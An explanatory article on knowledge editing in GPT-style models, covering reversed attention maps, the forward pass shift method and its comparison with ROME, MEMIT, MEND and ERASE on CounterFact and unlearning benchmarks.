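*Backward Lens* left attention out. Katz and Wolf (2024) studied it in *Reversed Attention*, a December preprint that was the first version of their 2025 study. An attention head gives each position a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of that position and earlier ones to get attention weights, and uses these weights to average the values. An output matrix then writes the result to the residual stream.

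The output matrix behaves much like FF2. After a step, the same input produces an output that has moved by −η·|x|²·δ, so the shift carries over. Queries and keys work differently. For each pair of positions, the backward pass computes

r = a·(s − s̄)/√w

Here a is the attention weight on a position, s measures how the loss would respond to more of that position's value, s̄ is the attention-weighted average of s, and w is the width of the head. A negative r means attending more to that position would lower the loss, so the step moves the query and the key toward each other. Because r is proportional to a, a position with almost no attention weight gets almost no correction, however useful its value would be.

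Katz and Wolf call the grid of these numbers the reversed attention map. They gave GPT2-xl the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", with "Florence" as the target. In the head with the strongest map, out of the model's 1,200, the step would increase attention to "Italy" and reduce it to "France".

To test whether strong reversed attention maps identify important heads, they switched off every head and turned them back on in order of map strength, measuring accuracy as they went. They compared this ordering with a random one and with causal mediation, which ranks heads by intervening on them one at a time. On a task that asks for a country's capital after five worked examples, GPT2-xl scored 0.42 with reversed attention, 0.40 with causal mediation and 0.19 with a random order. With only one example, causal mediation did better on several tasks, including antonyms (0.15 against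 0.07). Reversed attention needs much less computation, because it takes one forward and one backward pass per example instead of a forward pass for every head.

They also averaged the maps over training examples and added them to the model's attention on new prompts, without changing the weights. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT2-xl's accuracy rose from 0% to 94% at capitalising words, but reached only 8% at antonyms. The prompts must all have the same length and format, and ordinary gradient descent still does better. The intervention is good evidence that the maps contain usable information about a task. It doesn't show how much of a newly learned fact a gradient step would store in attention if it also updated the MLP layers.

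## Editing experiments and the comparison with ROME and MEMIT

If the shift is enough to change a model's answer, writing the target's embedding directly into FF2, without computing a gradient, should also change it. Katz and colleagues tested this with an editing method they call forward pass shift.

### Forward pass shift

For the Messi edit, the method runs "Lionel Messi plays for" through the model once. At one chosen layer, it records m, the list of activations that enters FF2 at the last token, "for". It then takes e, the embedding of "Paris", from the decoding matrix and updates the layer:

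new FF2 = FF2 + η·mᵀe

The layer's output for this prompt then changes by η·|m|²·e, by the same algebra as for a gradient step. With two neurons whose activations m are 2 and −0.5, and a step size η of 0.24, the layer adds about one extra copy of e, the vector for "Paris", to the residual stream.

A real gradient step would also subtract "Barcelona", write error vectors from the other five positions, and leave an imprint in FF1. Forward pass shift does none of this, and it doesn't account for how the layers above transform the error vector. It therefore tests whether adding the new answer is enough on its own.

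Katz and colleagues chose the settings for forward pass shift on GPT2-xl, which has 48 layers. For 50 CounterFact prompts, they looked for the smallest step size at each layer that made the target the model's top answer, and measured how much the edit harmed the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. They did the same for single steps of plain gradient descent and Adam. The smallest workable step size varied less for forward pass shift than for plain gradient descent, probably because error vectors differ more in length from prompt to prompt than embeddings do. Forward pass shift also did less harm than either kind of gradient step in the earlier layers, and about the same in the later ones.

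Layers 30 to 40 looked best. Katz and colleagues then tried step sizes from 0.14 to 0.26 and chose layer 35 and a step size of 0.24, which gave the best results on the same benchmark they later reported. Tuning on the test set somewhat inflates the scores. If a target has several tokens, the method writes only the first.

### How other editors choose what to write

Papers on editing often treat FF2 as a memory in which the key is the whole vector of activations entering the matrix and the value is the output it should return. Geva and colleagues instead studied the keys and values of single neurons. An editing method has to choose a key, a value and a layer.

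Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find the right layer to edit, they added noise to the subject of a prompt and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. On average across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT2-xl by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. MLP layers contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so ROME edits an MLP layer in the middle of the model and takes its key from the subject's last token.

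ROME averages the key over 50 random pieces of text followed by the subject, so that the edit depends less on context. For the value, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict the target, without changing any weights at this stage. A penalty discourages vectors that alter the model's predictions for "Lionel Messi is a". If r is the difference between this vector and the layer's current output, ROME makes the update

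new FF2 = FF2 + (C⁻¹m)ᵀr / (m·C⁻¹m)

The matrix C holds, for each pair of neurons, the average product of their activations, estimated from Wikipedia text. Dividing by m·C⁻¹m ensures that the layer returns exactly the chosen vector for the edited key. Of all the updates that do this, this one changes the layer's outputs for typical text the least.

The reasoning behind ROME's choice of layer has held up less well than the method. Later tests on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, showed almost no correlation between where causal tracing locates a fact and which layer is best to edit.

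*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. MEMIT optimises a change to the residual stream for each fact, then spreads that change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It edits the layers from lowest to highest, assigning each an equal share of the remaining change and recomputing the activations before editing the next. MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones rather than forcing an exact result. For a single fact, the algebra implies that a layer writes only a fraction s/(1 + s) of its share, where s = m·C⁻¹m and C now includes a large weight on old knowledge.

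MEND (Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate network to transform the inputs and error vectors that make up a gradient into a better update. It therefore relies on the same low-rank structure that Katz and colleagues use to interpret gradients.

Katz and colleagues consider the knowledge neurons method (Dai and colleagues, 2022) the closest earlier idea to theirs. It uses gradients to find neurons associated with a fact in BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and adds scaled embeddings to those neurons' values, whereas forward pass shift writes to every neuron in the layer. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT2-xl, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases after editing knowledge neurons, up from 22.2% before. Writing an embedding into FF2 is evidently not enough if the method picks the wrong neurons or changes too few. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization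 Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related edit for memorised passages, which changes the values of a few neurons so that they promote a distractor.

| Method | Key | Value | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass shift | Activations at the prompt's last token | The target's embedding | One late layer, found by search |
| ROME | Activations at the subject's last token, corrected by C | An optimised vector | One middle layer, found by causal tracing |
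| MEMIT | As in ROME, for many facts at once | A share of an optimised change | Several layers, found by causal tracing |
| MEND | The gradient's inputs, transformed by a trained network | The gradient's error vectors, transformed by the same network | Fixed before the network's training |
| Knowledge neurons | No list of activations; gradients select single neurons | The target's embedding, scaled | Wherever the selected neurons are |

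### Results on CounterFact

CounterFact, which Meng and Bau's team built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Each has a false statement to insert, two paraphrases of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts, which ask the same question about other subjects that share the original true answer. For the Messi edit, these would be prompts about other Barcelona players. A good edit changes the answer to the paraphrases without changing the answers to the neighbourhood prompts.

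Katz and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to GPT2-xl with each method. Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts for which the target became the top answer, and the paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of neighbourhood prompts that the model still answers correctly. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better. The figures are from the February 2024 preprint, and those for perplexity include standard deviations across edits.

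| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 ± 1.1 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 ± 786.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 ± 0.1 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 ± 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 ± 11.7 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 ± 1,392.7 |

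The neighbourhood scores are low even for good editors because the unedited model puts the true answer first only 11.2% of the time. The ROME paper used an easier measure, which counts a neighbourhood prompt as correct if the true answer is more probable than the false one. Unedited GPT2-xl scores 78.1% on that measure. The two sets of scores are not comparable, although they have the same names.

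Forward pass shift matches ROME on the edited prompt, which is impressive for a method that needs one forward pass and no optimisation. Its advantage over MEMIT in efficacy is less meaningful, because MEMIT is designed for large batches. Meng and colleagues report that, with 10,000 edits to GPT-J, efficacy on the easier measure was 98.9% for MEMIT, 50.2% for ROME and 15.7% for MEND. ROME had already begun to degrade at 32 edits.

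ROME generalises much better to paraphrases and barely affects the neighbours, but perplexity varies enormously after its edits. A few edits must have badly damaged the model, while most did little harm. Forward pass shift had no such failures on this measure.

Forward pass shift performs most like ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer. Fine-tuning scores 100, 46.1 and 5.6, and forward pass shift scores 99.4, 41.6 and 6.0. Both methods lose about half of the model's correct answers on neighbourhood prompts, and the gap between 5.6 and 6.0 is small enough to be chance. Forward pass shift therefore behaves much like the gradient it imitates, including the harm to similar prompts. This is better evidence for the shift mechanism than the 99.4% efficacy, because adding enough of "Paris" to the residual stream near the top of a model should produce "Paris" however models normally learn.

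The similar editing scores of forward pass shift and fine-tuning are not a direct test of the theory. The ROME paper fine-tunes with repeated Adam steps, and Katz and colleagues took their comparison code from the same research group, so their baseline was probably not a single plain gradient step. Different changes inside the model could also produce similar scores. And fine-tuning raised perplexity on ordinary text by about ten points, while forward pass shift raised it by 0.1.

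Katz and colleagues say that their method, forward pass shift, ties with ROME for the best efficacy among editors that do not seriously harm text generation. They set the cutoff for harm at 620 on a measure of how varied the generated text is. Fine-tuning layer 35 scored 618.5 and forward pass shift scored 622.5, with standard deviations above 20, so this cutoff is a weak reason to exclude fine-tuning, and the perplexity scores are a better one.

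### Why similar prompts change

The overlap formula for gradient steps also applies to forward pass shift, with e in place of −δ, so the edit pushes a prompt with activations m′ toward "Paris" in proportion to m′·m. The method takes m from the last token, "for". A prompt about another Barcelona player can end in the same words and have the same kind of answer, so it probably activates many of the same neurons at that token. Katz and colleagues also suggest that shared activation patterns cause the low neighbourhood score. Their choice of step size may have lowered the score further, because a larger step makes the edit more reliable on the intended prompt but increases the change to every overlapping prompt in the same proportion.

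ROME replaces the plain overlap with one corrected by C:

change in the layer's output = r·(m′·C⁻¹m) / (m·C⁻¹m)

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is often strongly active and the second rarely is, so C has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited prompt has activations (2, 1) and a neighbour has (2, 0), so only the first neuron is active in both. Under the plain formula, the neighbour receives 4/5 of the edit. With the correction, C⁻¹m is (0.5, 4), and the neighbour receives 1/5. ROME therefore stores most of the edit in the neuron that distinguishes the edited prompt from ordinary text.

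The correction protects typical text on average, so a neighbour that also shares the unusual activations will still change. It also requires computation in advance. MEMIT uses the same statistic, and its original implementation computed it by running the model over about 44 million tokens for each edited layer, though this only has to be done once per model.

The covariance term may not be the main reason ROME preserves facts about neighbouring subjects. ROME also takes its key from the subject's last token, where "Messi" and another player's name should produce quite different activations. CounterFact scores for the complete methods cannot separate the two effects. Running forward pass shift with the covariance correction, or at the subject's last token, would help separate them, but Katz and colleagues don't report either experiment.

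Reading the key at the subject creates a different problem. A GPT model processes "Messi" before "plays for", so its activations at "Messi" are the same in "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi was born in". ROME's edit therefore adds the same vector in both cases, and it should affect the later layers' output for only one of them. ROME's penalty on changing the model's predictions after "Lionel Messi is a" gives some protection. Researchers have since found that subject-focused edits over-generalise to other facts about the same subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts cannot detect this because they all concern other subjects.

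Examples in the ROME paper show that editors fail in different ways. Meng and colleagues edited GPT2-xl to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. After a MEND edit, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. After a ROME edit, it still gave Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer as the unedited model, and it generated text crediting Curie with inventing the first vaccine.

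### Editing knowledge or shifting outputs

Katz and colleagues present forward pass shift as a case study and don't recommend it over existing methods. They also warn that their results may blur the difference between editing knowledge and shifting outputs. A model that had learned that Messi plays for Paris should use the fact in other contexts without changing its answers about other players, whereas a model whose output had merely shifted would output "Paris" whenever the relevant neurons were active at the end of a prompt.

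The scores for forward pass shift look more like output shifting. The target became the top answer to fewer than half of the paraphrases, and the model lost nearly half of its correct answers about neighbours. Layer 35 is also late in the model, which leaves only 12 or 13 layers to combine the new information with anything else. But fine-tuning the same layer gives a similar pattern, so the problem isn't specific to the shortcut. Some of what people call teaching a model a fact by gradient descent may also be output shifting.

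### How reliable editing is now

Harder tests have lowered confidence in ROME and MEMIT too. Adapting CounterFact's prompts to each edit revealed side effects on neighbours that the original version missed. In longer generated passages, ROME and MEMIT keep the edited fact consistent within a limited scope, but other facts drift more than with other editors. Scores on short prompts were very weak predictors of performance on these longer texts.

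The old answer can also survive an edit. Work from 2025 calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer on standard tests but can still return to the original one under other prompts. For some methods, this happened in over 70% of cases. The original answer regains the higher probability in the later layers, at the last position. This matters for forward pass shift because it never subtracts the old answer, but nobody seems to have run this test on it.

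In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) call knowledge editing largely unsolved and its results brittle. They trained a small model with 31 million parameters from scratch on artificial facts, which in the basic version covered 120,000 subjects with six facts each. They then edited it with full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning and ROME. Because they had generated every fact themselves, they could measure an edit's side effects exactly instead of relying on a sample of neighbouring facts.

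Editing only some of the layers often worked better than editing all of them, but the best choice of layers depended on the method and the size of the edit. Methods like causal tracing were of limited help in choosing them. Restricting an update to low rank sometimes made it more effective. Fine-tuning also needed unaffected facts mixed into its training data to preserve the model's other knowledge. These facts play a similar role to ROME's covariance term. It was difficult to make the model forget a whole type of fact without severely damaging it. The model is tiny and its language artificial, so these findings are better evidence of how editing can fail than of how often it fails in a commercial model.

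Fine-tuning has a version of the superficial editing problem too. Iofinova and Alistarh cite Hong and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning a model to forget something often just suppresses the answer in the last layer. Kotha and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that translating a prompt into another language recovered knowledge that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) develops MEMIT's approach further. It computes the desired change by backpropagation only for the first edited layer, then obtains the targets for the remaining layers from a forward pass. Its example code edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. The method uses the forward pass differently from Katz and colleagues' shortcut, because it still optimises its first target.

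### Removing facts with ERASE

ERASE, by Waizman, Katz and Wolf (2026), uses gradient updates to remove facts. A "spectral filter" weakens updates along the main directions of the knowledge the model should keep. By the overlap formula, this should reduce the effect on other prompts, much as C⁻¹ does in ROME. ERASE also restricts the error signal to meaningful token positions.

The method trains on each example until the loss reaches a chosen level. The formula for the first error vector suggests why a stopping rule is useful. Updates fade as a model learns an answer, but when it unlearns one by simply increasing the loss, the weight p − 1 moves toward −1, so the updates don't fade once the model has forgotten the answer.

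On TOFU, a benchmark for forgetting fictional authors, ERASE had the best overall score across four model families and two sizes of forgetting task, and the models kept nearly all their original usefulness. On MUSE-News, which tests the removal of news articles, it had the strongest forgetting, the best retention of other knowledge, and the privacy score closest to that of a model retrained without the articles. ERASE doesn't need a separate reference model or an extra loss term for the knowledge to be kept.
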